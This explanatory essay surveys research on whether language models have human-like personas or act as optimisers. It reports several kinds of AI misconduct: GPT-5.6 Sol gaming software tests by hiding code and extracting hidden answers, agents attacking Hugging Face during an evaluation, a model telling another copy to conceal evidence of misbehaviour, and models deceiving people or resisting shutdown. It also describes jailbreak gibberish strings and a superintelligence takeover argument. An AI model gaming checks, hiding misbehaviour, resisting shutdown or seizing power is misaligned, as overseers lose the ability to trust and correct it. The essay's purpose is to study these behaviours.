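If a network uses character traits to determine the Assistant's behaviour, researchers should be able to find those traits in its activations. One method is to average the activations recorded while a model shows a trait, then subtract the average recorded while it doesn't. Suppose a network had only two activations, which averaged 5 and 2 during flattering replies and 1 and 2 during frank ones. The difference, (4, 0), would be its direction for flattery. Adding this direction to the activations should make the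 replies more flattering, and subtracting it should make them franker. Real models have thousands of activations in each layer, but the arithmetic is the same.

In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues found directions of this kind, which they called persona vectors, for evil, flattery and the tendency to invent facts. Adding one of these vectors causes the corresponding behaviour. Marks and colleagues emphasise that activity along the same vector changes whether instructions or training bring out the trait. We should expect this if both are ways of selecting which character the network plays.

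In a related study, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI examined versions of GPT-4o with emergent misalignment, using a tool that splits activations into many simpler patterns called features. One feature, which they named "toxic persona", became more active after the bad training. Strengthening it increased the misbehaviour, and weakening it reduced the misbehaviour. The feature also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary documents, so the bad training seems to have drawn on something the network had learned from text about such people.

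Lu and colleagues found a direction in models' activations that places the Assistant at one extreme of these characters, near helpful human professionals. When they pushed the activations the other way, models seemed to stop identifying as AI assistants. Some conversations, such as emotional ones, also moved the activations away from the Assistant's end. The direction already exists in the base model, before any training as an assistant.

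Together these studies are good evidence that models have human-like concepts of character, and that these concepts affect what the Assistant does. When researchers changed a pattern inside the model, the behaviour changed with it, which is stronger evidence than finding that a pattern matches a topic.

### Unspoken words

Whether language models process information as people do is a harder question. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), a paper from Anthropic, examines whether the company's Claude models contain anything like the workspace described by global workspace theory. According to this theory, many specialised processes run in the brain without our awareness, and a piece of information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace, where other processes can use it, including those for speech and deliberate reasoning.

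They began with the idea that we can usually put conscious thoughts into words, and looked for activations that make a model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later. To find them, they measured how a small change in one layer's activations affects the final layer, and averaged the effect over a thousand texts. The averaging matters because it picks out a general readiness to say a word and discounts whatever the pattern happens to do in one text. Apart from a rescaling step, the calculation is:

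word scores = W × (J × h)

Here h is the list of activations, J is the table of average effects on the final layer, and W is the table the model uses to turn final activations into word scores. The highest-scoring words are those the model is ready to output, even if it never does. Gurnee and colleagues call the part of the activations that carries these words the J-space.

The researchers gave the model the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and it answered 8. In the middle layers, the list included "spider", a word that appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6. On 50 questions that required a similar hidden step, swapping the hidden concept changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer to the matching one 70 per cent of the time.

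The model seems to use the hidden concept, "spider", before it has the answer, "8". Gurnee and colleagues tested whether swapping the concept worked only because the pattern for "spider" contains some of the pattern for "8". When they swapped the answers directly, the swap worked only in later layers than swapping the concept did.

The method also found plans. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", the model finished the couplet with "Prepared to face the coming fight". The word "fight" was in the J-space before the second line began, and replacing it there with "light" changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light". Unlike the model in the game of twenty questions, which had not settled on an object, this model had settled on its last word in advance and chose an earlier word to suit it.

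Much of what a model does bypasses the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its J-space. The model then identified the passage as French, and when they asked for a famous author in the same language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. Yet it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected an inserted French sentence. It must therefore have had other information about the language, which it used for writing but not for answering questions.

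The researchers also suppressed the ten strongest J-space patterns at each point in a text. Under the heaviest suppression, accuracy on questions with a hidden step fell almost to zero, but the model could still answer multiple-choice questions and judge whether a text was positive or negative. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less if the model wrote out its working. This may be because written steps replace ones it would otherwise have to hold internally, much as people use paper for long sums.

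### How much like a conscious mind?

A small set of thoughts that one can report and reason with, alongside much more automatic processing, sounds a lot like human consciousness. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether models have subjective experience. They also do not claim that a model has the brain's architecture, in which separate specialised systems compete to put information into the workspace, which then broadcasts it back to them.

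Dehaene and Naccache (2026), neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, compare the model with the brain in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* They commented on drafts of the work they discuss. They call the finding a landmark, but list several differences. Loops of activity can sustain a thought in the brain, whereas a language model processes each token in a single pass from the first layer to the last. It can extend a train of thought only by producing more tokens and reading them back. It also lacks a body and a lasting memory of its own past.

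Gurnee and colleagues noted in their first draft that evidence for one important feature was missing. When a person sees something at the edge of visibility, brain activity either spreads widely or dies away, with little in between. In an analysis they added later, they looked for something similar by feeding the network a blend of two country names in sentences about, for example, a place somebody wanted to visit. In the early layers the activations followed the proportions of the blend. About a third of the way through the network, they began to switch sharply to one country or the other.

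Capacity is harder to compare. People can hold three or four items in working memory, while the J-space typically has about 25 active words. But many of these are different words for the same idea, and Dehaene and Naccache report that later analyses found about six distinct ideas.

The experiments are strong evidence that some of a model's reasoning uses concepts it can report, because altering those concepts changes the conclusion. The comparison with consciousness is less certain. Gurnee and colleagues were studying their employer's models, and Dehaene and Naccache were assessing a result that fits their own theory. It would help if researchers with no stake in the company or the theory repeated the work, which they could do on models whose weights are public.

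### Adding without carrying

Another Anthropic study, from 2025, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. It found two routes working in parallel, a process quite unlike the one people learn at school. One route estimates the total, and the other works out its last digit from the 6 and the 9. If the first route narrows the total to between 88 and 97, and the second gives a last digit of 5, the total must be 95.

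When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. Neither of the two routes involves carrying. Pretraining rewards a model for producing the right total and explanations like the ones people write, but doesn't require the explanation to match the calculation.

Dehaene and Naccache compare this with human introspection, which also fails in many situations. The shoppers who explained their choice of stockings made a similar mistake. Although the model's way of adding was not much like ours, it made a human-like mistake about its own reasoning.

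Whether a process counts as human-like can also depend on how closely we look. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. They found 21, then 42, then 49 in successively later layers, the order in which a person would calculate them. Yet each step might involve parallel routes like those in the earlier study, so a person and a model could go through the same steps but carry out each one differently.

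Models also count things that people rarely count. A model tracks the number of characters in a line of text to determine where the line should end. When Gurnee and colleagues asked how many characters one line had, the model's answer was 46. After they changed the count in the J-space, its answer was 65, but the same change did not affect where the model broke the line when it was writing.

### Pandas and nonsense

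Image classifiers, which sort photographs by what they show, are an older example of models that process information differently from people. In 2014 researchers calculated which tiny change to each pixel in a photograph of a panda would most mislead a classifier, then added the resulting faint pattern to the photograph. The picture looked the same to people, but the classifier labelled it a gibbon with more than 99 per cent confidence.

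Developers have since made classifiers harder to fool by training them on altered images, but Carlsmith writes in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that image models are still vulnerable to alterations that would not fool a person. He adds that they can be reliable enough for practical use, even on unfamiliar pictures. A classifier may therefore agree with us about almost every ordinary photograph but rely on details that we ignore. Someone who deliberately changes those details can make it mislabel a picture that we would still recognise.

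Language models have a similar weakness. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues found strings of near-gibberish that made models comply with harmful requests they would normally refuse. Marks and colleagues suggest that such a string exploits a fault in the network, which disrupts its portrayal of the Assistant. The network seems unlikely to treat the string as evidence that the Assistant has become less principled. Zou and colleagues also chose strings that made the reply begin with something like "Sure", and a character who has begun by agreeing will probably continue.

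That explains why the model continues once it has agreed, but not why gibberish makes it agree. To explain that, we have to look at how the network processes text rather than at the Assistant's character.

### An alien playing human parts?

Yudkowsky and Soares think that modern AI is much stranger than its conversation suggests. *Grown, Not Crafted*, a page in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that these systems violate many assumptions people usually make about machines. In Carlsmith's reconstruction of their argument, training gives an AI a tangle of strange drives that happened to lead to highly rewarded behaviour. If so, the friendly assistant is only a role that an alien process has learned to play. A popular image of this idea is a shoggoth, a tentacled monster, wearing a mask.

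Marks and colleagues contrast the shoggoth view with the "operating system" view. On this view, the network is like a computer running a simulation, and the Assistant is like a person inside the simulation. The computer has no goals that could conflict with the Assistant's, so somebody who fully understood the Assistant would understand all of the system's goals.

Yudkowsky argues that predicting human text perfectly can require abilities that the writers never used. In his example, each line of a list on the internet gives a large number followed by the two prime numbers that produce it when multiplied. The person who made the list could start with the primes and multiply them, but a program that predicts every line correctly from left to right would have to start with the product and find its factors, which is far harder. This is a good reason not to assume that a network works like the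 people it imitates, but it doesn't follow that the network has alien motives.

On the other side, Carlsmith points out that models learn what people mean by "helpful" and "honest" early in training, before developers try to shape their motives. Natural selection could not have given our ancestors the goal of spreading their genes, because they had no concept of genes. A model already has the relevant concepts, so its motives are more likely to form around them, though Carlsmith accepts that a system can understand honesty without caring about it. Marks and colleagues add that it is simpler for training to adapt a character the network can already play than to build a new agent from scratch, just as evolution turned the same forelimb bones into arms and wings.

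Both readings predict that researchers will find a concept of honesty inside a model, because a model that is only playing an honest character also has to understand honesty. Testing whether the concept controls what the model does is more informative. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write about its principles whenever somebody interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. They then placed it in situations where it had apparently invented a software bug, and asked for a progress report without asking it to reflect. Its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 before the training to 0.07 after it, on a scale from 0 (openly admitting the invention) to 1 (presenting it as real). When they removed the model's internal patterns for words such as "ethical" and "truth", the score rose to 0.22.

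Removing the same patterns from the model as it was before this training made no difference, so the removal did not simply make the model worse at everything. In a second test, which involved instructions to deceive users, removing such patterns reversed only part of the improvement. The results support the view that human concepts organise at least some of the model's behaviour, though other things may too.

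Researchers can also look at what a network does when it isn't playing the Assistant. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual markers of a dialogue. The model continued the text as if the request were part of a computer file. This test might have revealed any alien agent with its own plans that was playing the Assistant, but the output resembled a base model's.

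In another test, the researchers wrote a user's message in which a coin toss decides between a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 likes (a probability problem) and one it dislikes (planning to poison a city's water). The message stopped just before the result. Although the model was completing the user's words, 88 per cent of the time it continued with the result that led to the task it liked, and 1 per cent of the time with the other result. Across many versions of the test, the base model usually gave the two results about equal probability.

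Something like a preference had therefore spread beyond the Assistant's own lines. Defenders of the alien reading can say that the network itself has preferences, while their opponents can say that the Assistant's traits have carried over to other characters. But any decent person would share this preference, so the test provides no evidence of alien goals.

A model could also fall between the two views. Suppose developers train a model to deny all knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a character who knows about the Games and lies. Or it could switch, whenever the subject comes up, to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020 and who honestly doesn't know. In the second case, the user is misled although no character has lied. Each character would be human-like, but the mechanism that switches between them would not be. Researchers could tell the two cases apart by checking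 whether the patterns for deception become active when the model denies knowing about the Games.

The two readings also lead us to expect different kinds of misbehaviour. If the underlying drives are alien, models should sometimes pursue goals that make no sense to us. When Carlsmith wrote his essay, he knew of no especially worrying case of this. Models had deceived people or resisted shutdown, but mostly for recognisable reasons, such as finishing a task or staying in character. He warned that this could change fast, and he still finds it plausible that fully understanding current models would reveal strange motives.

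Researchers find legible features partly because they look for them, which is a problem for all the evidence from inside the network. Gurnee and colleagues' method can only return words, so whatever it finds will look at least somewhat like human thought. Marks and colleagues mention that features carried over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than ones a model develops later. If so, researchers would mostly find the features that fit the persona account.

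The J-space never accounts for more than a tenth of the variation in a model's activations, but the amount of variation is a poor measure of importance. In another set of questions with a hidden step, Gurnee and colleagues split the pattern for each hidden concept into a part that lay in the J-space and a much larger remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer as intended in 61 per cent of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 28 per cent. When they also stopped the remainder from affecting the J-space, swapping it worked in only 6 per cent of trials.

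This is the right kind of test because it measures the effect of the part nobody can read instead of assuming there is none. But the questions were about facts, such as what follows from a country being China rather than France. A hidden motive might behave differently, especially if it worked as an automatic habit, like the one that kept the model writing in Spanish.

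## Do language models behave like optimisers?

Calling a language model an optimiser can mean that its developers optimised it, that it searches for good answers as it runs, or that its behaviour fits a stable goal. Each claim needs its own evidence. Natural selection optimised the eye, but an eye doesn't search for anything. A chess program does search, but if a coin toss before each move decided whether it should try to win or lose, its play wouldn't fit a stable goal.

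Every language model is made by optimisation, because pretraining and reinforcement learning both reliably reach a tiny, highly ranked part of all the possible settings of a network's parameters. But the finished network could still be more like the eye, which is a product of optimisation, than like the chess program, which is itself an optimiser.

### Searching now or learning in advance

A machine can search for a good answer when a problem comes up, or it can learn beforehand what good answers look like. Beren's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* calls the first method direct optimisation and the second amortised optimisation, because the computation used for learning is spread over all the answers the machine later gives. Learning takes a lot of computation but each answer afterwards takes little, so the method is worthwhile if the machine answers enough questions.

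Deep Blue was mainly a direct optimiser. If each player has about 30 legal moves, a program that looks four moves ahead has to consider 810,000 (30⁴) sequences, and one that looks six moves ahead has to consider 729 million. An amortised chess program would be a neural network trained on millions of positions and the moves that strong players chose in them. Given a new position, it would calculate a move in a single pass, without considering any replies.

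If the rules changed to let pawns move backwards too, a direct optimiser with the new rule in its code would use it at once, but the network would probably keep playing by the old rules until it had learned from new games.

With enough computing power, a direct optimiser finds the best possible move, while more computing power brings an amortised one closer to the answer its training examples would lead us to expect. Beren gives the example of asking a language model for a textbook from 2100 that explains how to make AI safe. The model's training text contains no such book, only people's guesses about what one might contain, so a better predictor would write a more convincing guess.

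Many game-playing programs combine the two methods. In AlphaGo, a network suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning, and a search starts from those suggestions. According to Beren, people combine them too. We act mostly from habit when a task is familiar or we are distracted, but can plan ahead when the task is new and we are able to concentrate. So a machine that mixes habit with search resembles a person in that respect.

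### Does a language model search?

A language model is mostly an amortised optimiser, because developers usually finish training it before anybody uses it. After reinforcement learning, the model repeats and generalises the behaviour that earned high scores, but it need not aim to get them.

Training could still produce a network that searches internally, if searching is the best way to get the right answers. AI safety researchers call such a network a mesa-optimiser. Beren thinks a powerful search would be hard to fit into producing a single token, because a thorough search needs many repeated steps and the network has a fixed number of layers. Small searches may be possible. For example, language models can learn to fit a straight line to data, and Beren suggests they may do this by improving a guess step by step inside the network. The Claude model that settled on a rhyme before starting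 its line was also working towards a target, though the experiment did not show that it had compared several rhymes.

A model can search much more easily by writing, because it can propose a step, read it back and try something else. Beren considers written reasoning a basic form of direct optimisation. For instance, a model repairing a faulty program may change a line, run the tests, read the error message and change another line. The model has learned in training which changes are worth trying, so it combines habit and search much as AlphaGo does.

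Language models search when developers let them write at length or use tools, but this doesn't show that they have a stable goal. A model could search for a bug in one conversation and for a birthday present in the next.

### Paying to go round in circles

There is a well-known argument that any sufficiently capable agent will behave as if it had a stable goal, however its makers built it. In Yudkowsky's version, an agent with inconsistent preferences wastes things it values. Strong enough optimisation removes waste that is easy to detect, so we should not be able to predict any inconsistency in a very capable agent.

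The standard example of such waste is a money pump. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay $1 to exchange any item for one it prefers. It starts with A. A trader offers C for A and $1, and the agent accepts because it prefers C. The trader next offers B for C and $1, then A for B and $1, and the agent accepts both times. It now has A again but is $3 poorer, and the trader can start over. An agent that ranked A above B and B above C would have refused the first trade.

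John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem that connects consistent preferences with maximising. A utility function gives each outcome a score, and an agent maximises expected utility if it always chooses the option with the highest average score, weighted by probability. If A scores 10 and B scores 4, an even chance of either is worth 7. The theorem states that an agent's preferences fit some utility function in this way exactly when they meet four conditions:

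- Completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble between X and Z to the same gamble between Y and Z.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and another is worse.

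The agent that lost $3 violated transitivity. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson claims to give compelling arguments of this kind for the first three conditions. According to this reasoning, if capable agents avoid such losses, they will meet the conditions and behave like utility maximisers.

### What the theorem leaves out

Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, objects that any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a robot that only twitches at random perfectly maximises a function that gives 1 to exactly the twitches it makes and 0 to everything else. Roko had made a similar objection about scoring whole histories. If every behaviour maximises something, we can't infer from the theorem that a capable machine will pursue goals in any ordinary sense.

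In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, Ngo (2019) imagines a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. The traveller has wasted $150 if they care only about which city they are in, but they may care about the whole journey and like round trips. We can call the traveller inconsistent only if we assume that their preferences are about states of the world at a single moment.

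That assumption excludes some goals that people have. Ngo's example is a writer who wants at least one person to read their book every year for a thousand years. The state of the world at any one moment might not show whether the writer has succeeded. The traveller also never returns to the same state, since they are older and remember the trip. Somebody has to decide which differences between outcomes matter, much as somebody has to choose the ranking of outcomes used to measure optimisation in bits. Ngo later added that he was no longer confident in his two definitions of coherence but stood by the broad argument.

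Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, points out that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't mention losses. Other cited theorems do, but they either concern only an agent's beliefs or assume that its preferences are complete. Thornley thinks an agent could do without complete preferences. Suppose you have no preference between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album. If you were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make you prefer it. The dollar might well make no difference, and then you have what Thornley calls a preferential gap.

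A trader could try to exploit the gap by offering you the album for the egg and the dollar, then the egg alone for the album. If you accept both trades, you lose a dollar. You can prevent this by never choosing anything worse than an option you have already turned down. You gave up the egg with the dollar, so you refuse the egg without it and keep the album. Thornley shows that this rule never forces you to act against your preferences if your strict preferences are transitive, you know which trades are coming and you can predict your own later choices. An agent can therefore avoid these losses without maximising expected utility.

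### Can training supply the missing step?

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies to Shah that coherence arguments still describe a pressure towards such behaviour. Agents that lose out through inconsistency have a reason to become more consistent, and the people who build them have a reason to make them so. This claim is weaker than saying that every capable agent must be a maximiser, and easier to defend. But the pressure may be small, and it operates only on losses that somebody notices or that training penalises.

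*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2024) uses narrower assumptions, that the world involves no chance and that what matters is the state at some final time. This avoids the problem with round trips, but only by assuming that the agent cares about how things turn out, which Shah and Ngo say needs an argument.

For some language models, training gives us a reason to accept the assumption. If developers reward a model only when its program passes the tests, changing a line back and forth uses up time and brings no reward, so training weakens the habit, though it could in theory survive. The same reasoning does not apply to a base model, because pretraining rewards accurate prediction of text, including text by people who contradict themselves.

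Thornley's objection partly holds, because training a model to avoid losses could give it his rule about rejected options instead of complete preferences. But a programming agent with a few preferential gaps would still work towards passing the tests. The argument is therefore a reasonable prediction about models that developers train on results, at least for the kinds of result they reward. Researchers have to measure how consistent actual models are.

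### Fitting utilities to a model's choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a utility function could describe language models' stated preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They gave 23 models pairs of these outcomes and asked which one each model would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They asked about each pair several times and in both orders, to estimate how often a model chose one outcome over the other.

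They described each outcome by an average utility, μ, and a spread, σ, because a model's answers may vary. The chance of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ turns the result into a probability using the bell curve. If the averages are 3 and 1 and both squared spreads are 2, the fraction is 2/2, or 1, and the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues adjusted the averages and spreads to fit some of a model's choices, then checked how well they predicted others.

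The predictions improved as models became larger. Preference cycles, like those of the agent in the money pump, became rarer, and in the largest models they occurred in fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples. Random choices between each pair would have produced cycles in a quarter of triples. In larger models, the utility of a gamble was also closer to the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. Simple calculations on the models' activations could also predict the utilities, and did so more successfully in larger models.

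Mazeika and colleagues also asked language models open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models' answers matched the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models develop coherent value systems as they get larger.

The results are good evidence that large models don't answer such questions at random, but weaker evidence that they have goals. A model that ranks a world with less disease above one with more may never act on that ranking, just as many people don't. The results also fit the idea that developers have trained models to play a persona, since a network playing a character with settled opinions would give consistent answers too. Small models may have scored badly partly because they had trouble understanding the questions.

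The method may also make models look more decided than they are. A model that could answer only "A" or "B" couldn't decline to compare two outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues treat stronger and steadier choices as a sign of completeness, but they don't report Thornley's test, which is to improve one outcome slightly and see whether the model then prefers it. And because they combined answers from both orders of the outcomes, a model that always answered "A" would count as indifferent between them, even though its answers didn't depend on what the outcomes were.

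A language model can express different preferences depending on how it is asked. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, yet they note that the model may deny such a preference when asked outright. Their utility function fits the model's answers to one kind of question, and we would need evidence about its actions to know which kind of answer, if either, guides what it does.

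One finding suggests that larger language models are more like people, and less like an ideal maximiser with one steady goal, than smaller models are. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a larger sum later. Larger models' answers more closely fitted hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of money falls steeply over short delays and more gently over long ones, as it tends to for people. Suppose a sum's present value is the sum divided by one plus the delay in months. Then $1,000 now is better than $1,500 in a month, which is worth only $750. But if both payments are a year further away, they are worth about $77 and $107, so the larger one seems better. An agent that discounts like this will plan to wait for the larger sum, then change its mind when the year is up.

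### Consistent mistakes and random ones

A model's mistakes can also be evidence of whether it is pursuing the wrong goal. An agent that competently pursues a wrong goal should err in the same direction each time, while an agent with no steady goal should err in many directions. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured this by giving models the same task many times and splitting the error into two parts. Bias is the distance between the average answer and the correct one. Variance is how much the answers differ from their own average. They define incoherence as the share of the total error that comes from variance.

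The table works this out for three imaginary models whose correct answer is 10.

| Answers in four attempts | Average | Bias squared | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 7, 7, 7 | 7 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 10, 4, 10, 4 | 7 | 9 | 9 | 0.5 |
| 13, 7, 13, 7 | 10 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

Hägele and colleagues adapted this calculation to multiple-choice questions and programming tasks. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, generally with at least 30 attempts at each question. On every task where they could measure incoherence, it rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions the model took.

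Harder questions take longer, so difficulty alone might have explained this. To check, Hägele and colleagues compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The two groups were about equally accurate, but errors in the longer attempts were substantially more incoherent.

Within the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors overall. Their errors were more consistent than those of smaller models on easy questions, but equally or less consistent on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy.

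In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained networks to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance. The researchers suggest that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to follow it reliably over many steps. The usual worry about AI is nearly the opposite, that a machine will be very good at pursuing the wrong objective.

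Combining several attempts can reduce incoherence, since averaging cancels random errors. Letting models reason more also reduced it slightly in most cases. But Hägele and colleagues note that averaging is often impractical for a machine that acts in the world. An agent that has already deleted a file or sent an email can't average that action with a better attempt. The researchers expect advanced AI to cause accidents more often than it consistently pursues a harmful goal.

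That forecast goes somewhat beyond the measurements. Incoherence is the proportion of error that comes from variance, so it can rise while a model becomes more reliable. If one model has a bias of 60 and a variance of 40, and a better one has a bias of 2 and a variance of 8, incoherence doubles from 0.4 to 0.8 even though variance falls by four-fifths. Random results also don't show that a model's goal is random. A weak chess player, for example, may try to win every game and still lose in a different way each time.

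Hägele and colleagues also acknowledge that they can measure bias only where there is a correct answer. They believe the training objectives for their tasks matched what people wanted in every important way, but they expect bias to dominate as models improve when developers reward the wrong thing by mistake.

*Utility Engineering* and *The Hot Mess of AI* measure different things, which is why they can seem to disagree about whether larger models are more coherent. A model can rank outcomes consistently when it answers with a single letter, and still be unreliable when it has to take a hundred steps towards one of them. People also often have consistent preferences but pursue them unreliably.

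### Cheating on the test

The reward and the intention can differ in software tests, because developers want a program that works but can automatically check only whether it passes the tests. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol often exploited this difference. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

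METR tried to measure GPT-5.6's 50% time horizon. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* defines this as the length of task, measured by how long people need, that a model completes half the time. The estimate depended on how METR counted the attempts in which the model cheated.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | About 11.3 hours (95% interval: 5 to 40) |
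| Leave them out | 71 hours (95% interval: 13 to 11,400) |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, only 5 of METR's 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer, so the two higher estimates lie far outside the range that the tests can measure well. METR judged from other evidence that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, though METR states that the review did not change its conclusions.

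The table also illustrates a problem with measuring optimisation power, because the same behaviour looks very capable or only moderately so depending on whose ranking of outcomes we use. The cheating attempts succeeded if we rank outcomes by whether the tests pass, but failed if we rank them by what the task's designers wanted.

We would expect a system that pushes towards a high score by any available route to cheat. Cheating is harder to explain if the system is imitating a conscientious programmer. During an evaluation, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR reported in August 2026 that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked.

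But a system can behave like this without having the score as its goal. If looking for weaknesses in the tests earned rewards during training, reinforcement learning would have strengthened the habit, and an amortised optimiser would carry it into new tasks. People also cheat in exams, so the behaviour is compatible with a human-like character. METR adds that prompts and the exact wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats. If changing a few words in the instructions greatly reduced cheating, that would be evidence against a fixed desire for high scores, though the model might also cheat less because it expected to be caught.

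Researchers could try to test whether a model is pursuing a high score or just repeating learned tricks by giving it a kind of scorer it never encountered in training. A model with only a few learned tricks should try those and fail. If the model instead investigated the new scorer, found an unfamiliar weakness and changed its method whenever somebody fixed that weakness, it would meet Yudkowsky's test for an optimiser, because "it is trying to raise its score" would predict its behaviour better than any list of tricks.

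### Goals that last as long as a task

Language models behave most like optimisers when they work on a long task that software can check. They search by trying things and reading the results, and knowing what earns a high score helps predict what they will do, including some things their developers didn't want. They behave much less like optimisers in ordinary conversation, where we can usually predict more from the persona and the user's request than from any goal we could attribute to the network.

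Language models are probably becoming more like optimisers. Developers increasingly train them on results, which strengthens behaviour that achieves those results. METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at about 11 hours even when it counted all cheating as failure, and a model can't finish many tasks of that length unless it keeps working towards the same end. Hägele and colleagues tested older models, and their findings don't rule out newer ones getting better at pursuing a goal consistently. The findings do give us reason to expect that when newer models fail, they will often fail unpredictably.

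There is much less evidence for a goal that outlasts the task. Such a goal would lead a model to pursue the same unrequested end in unrelated settings, such as trying to obtain extra computing power both when booking a trip and when editing an essay. Mazeika and colleagues found stable rankings of outcomes, but mostly in models' stated preferences. METR thought OpenAI would probably have detected systematic attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol to gain power, because the model's other misbehaviour was so easy to see, but warned that this reasoning may not hold for later models. OpenAI had shared incidents in which the model tried to instruct another copy to conceal evidence of misbehaviour, so a future model that seems to behave well may only be better at hiding what it does.

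## What does each view imply for making AI safe?

If an AI model is an optimiser, the main danger is the outcome it steers towards, and its pleasant manner shouldn't reassure developers. If it has human-like dispositions, developers can assess its character, as we do before giving a person power. Many researchers draw on both views but disagree about how much to rely on each.

### The argument for disaster

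Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill us all. In his reply of November 2025, Carlsmith, a philosopher who was about to join Anthropic, reconstructs their argument roughly as follows:

1. Anything like current training will give AIs a tangle of strange motives that happened to produce high-scoring behaviour.
2. What an AI with such motives most wants is a world that is worth almost nothing to us.
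3. A superintelligent AI could take over the world and get what it most wants.
4. So if we build a superintelligence with such methods, it will take over and create a world worth almost nothing to us.

The first premise rests on how developers make AIs. *Why does gradient descent matter?*, a page in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, explains that developers choose which new ability to train for, but not how the network achieves it. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the network's numbers, stumbles on a solution that mostly works, and it might stumble on strange motives in the same way.

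Yudkowsky illustrated the second premise in a 2023 interview with what he called a wild guess. A machine trained to predict humans might come to like tiny things that count as human by its own definition but are much easier to predict than real people. A world full of them could fully satisfy the machine without containing any people. He and Soares also expect at least one of an AI's many preferences to be open-ended, meaning the AI could always get a little more of what it wants by using more matter and energy.

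The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes an AI that is indifferent to people and kills them either as a side effect of pursuing its own goals or as a step towards those goals. Yudkowsky and Soares reject the portrayal in *The Matrix* of machines disgusted by human emotion, because disgust is itself a human reaction.

### Is training like natural selection?

Yudkowsky and Soares support the first premise with an analogy to human evolution. Natural selection favoured genes that left more copies of themselves, but it gave people desires for things like sex and sweet food rather than a desire to spread their genes. Acting on those desires usually did spread genes in the conditions our ancestors lived in, but we now use contraception and eat ice cream. Training might similarly reward one thing and produce a desire for another, and people might not notice until the machine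 had new options.

Carlsmith's main objection is that models, unlike our ancestors, have the relevant concepts early on, which makes human-like motives more likely, though he accepts that it doesn't guarantee them. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another page in the book's supplement, points out that nobody has to get drunk to predict what drunk people will say. A machine could likewise predict what friendly people will say without being friendly.

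Quintin Pope, a machine-learning researcher, objected in 2023 that the analogy compares the wrong things. He distinguishes three levels in any learner.

| Level | In people | In a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Sets up the learning | Genome | Training code |
| Stores what the learner has learned | Connections between brain cells | The network's adjustable numbers |
| Applies it to the present situation | Activity of brain cells | Activations |

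Natural selection works on the genome, while training works directly on the network's numbers. A baby born today has a genome similar to a Stone Age hunter's, but it doesn't inherit what the hunter learned, and its brain learns from a different world. Comparing ourselves with our ancestors is therefore like comparing two models trained with the same code on different data. The usual worry about AI is that a single model will behave well in training and badly afterwards. Two separately trained models will usually differ more than one model between two situations, so Pope thinks the analogy with evolution makes training look less reliable than it is.

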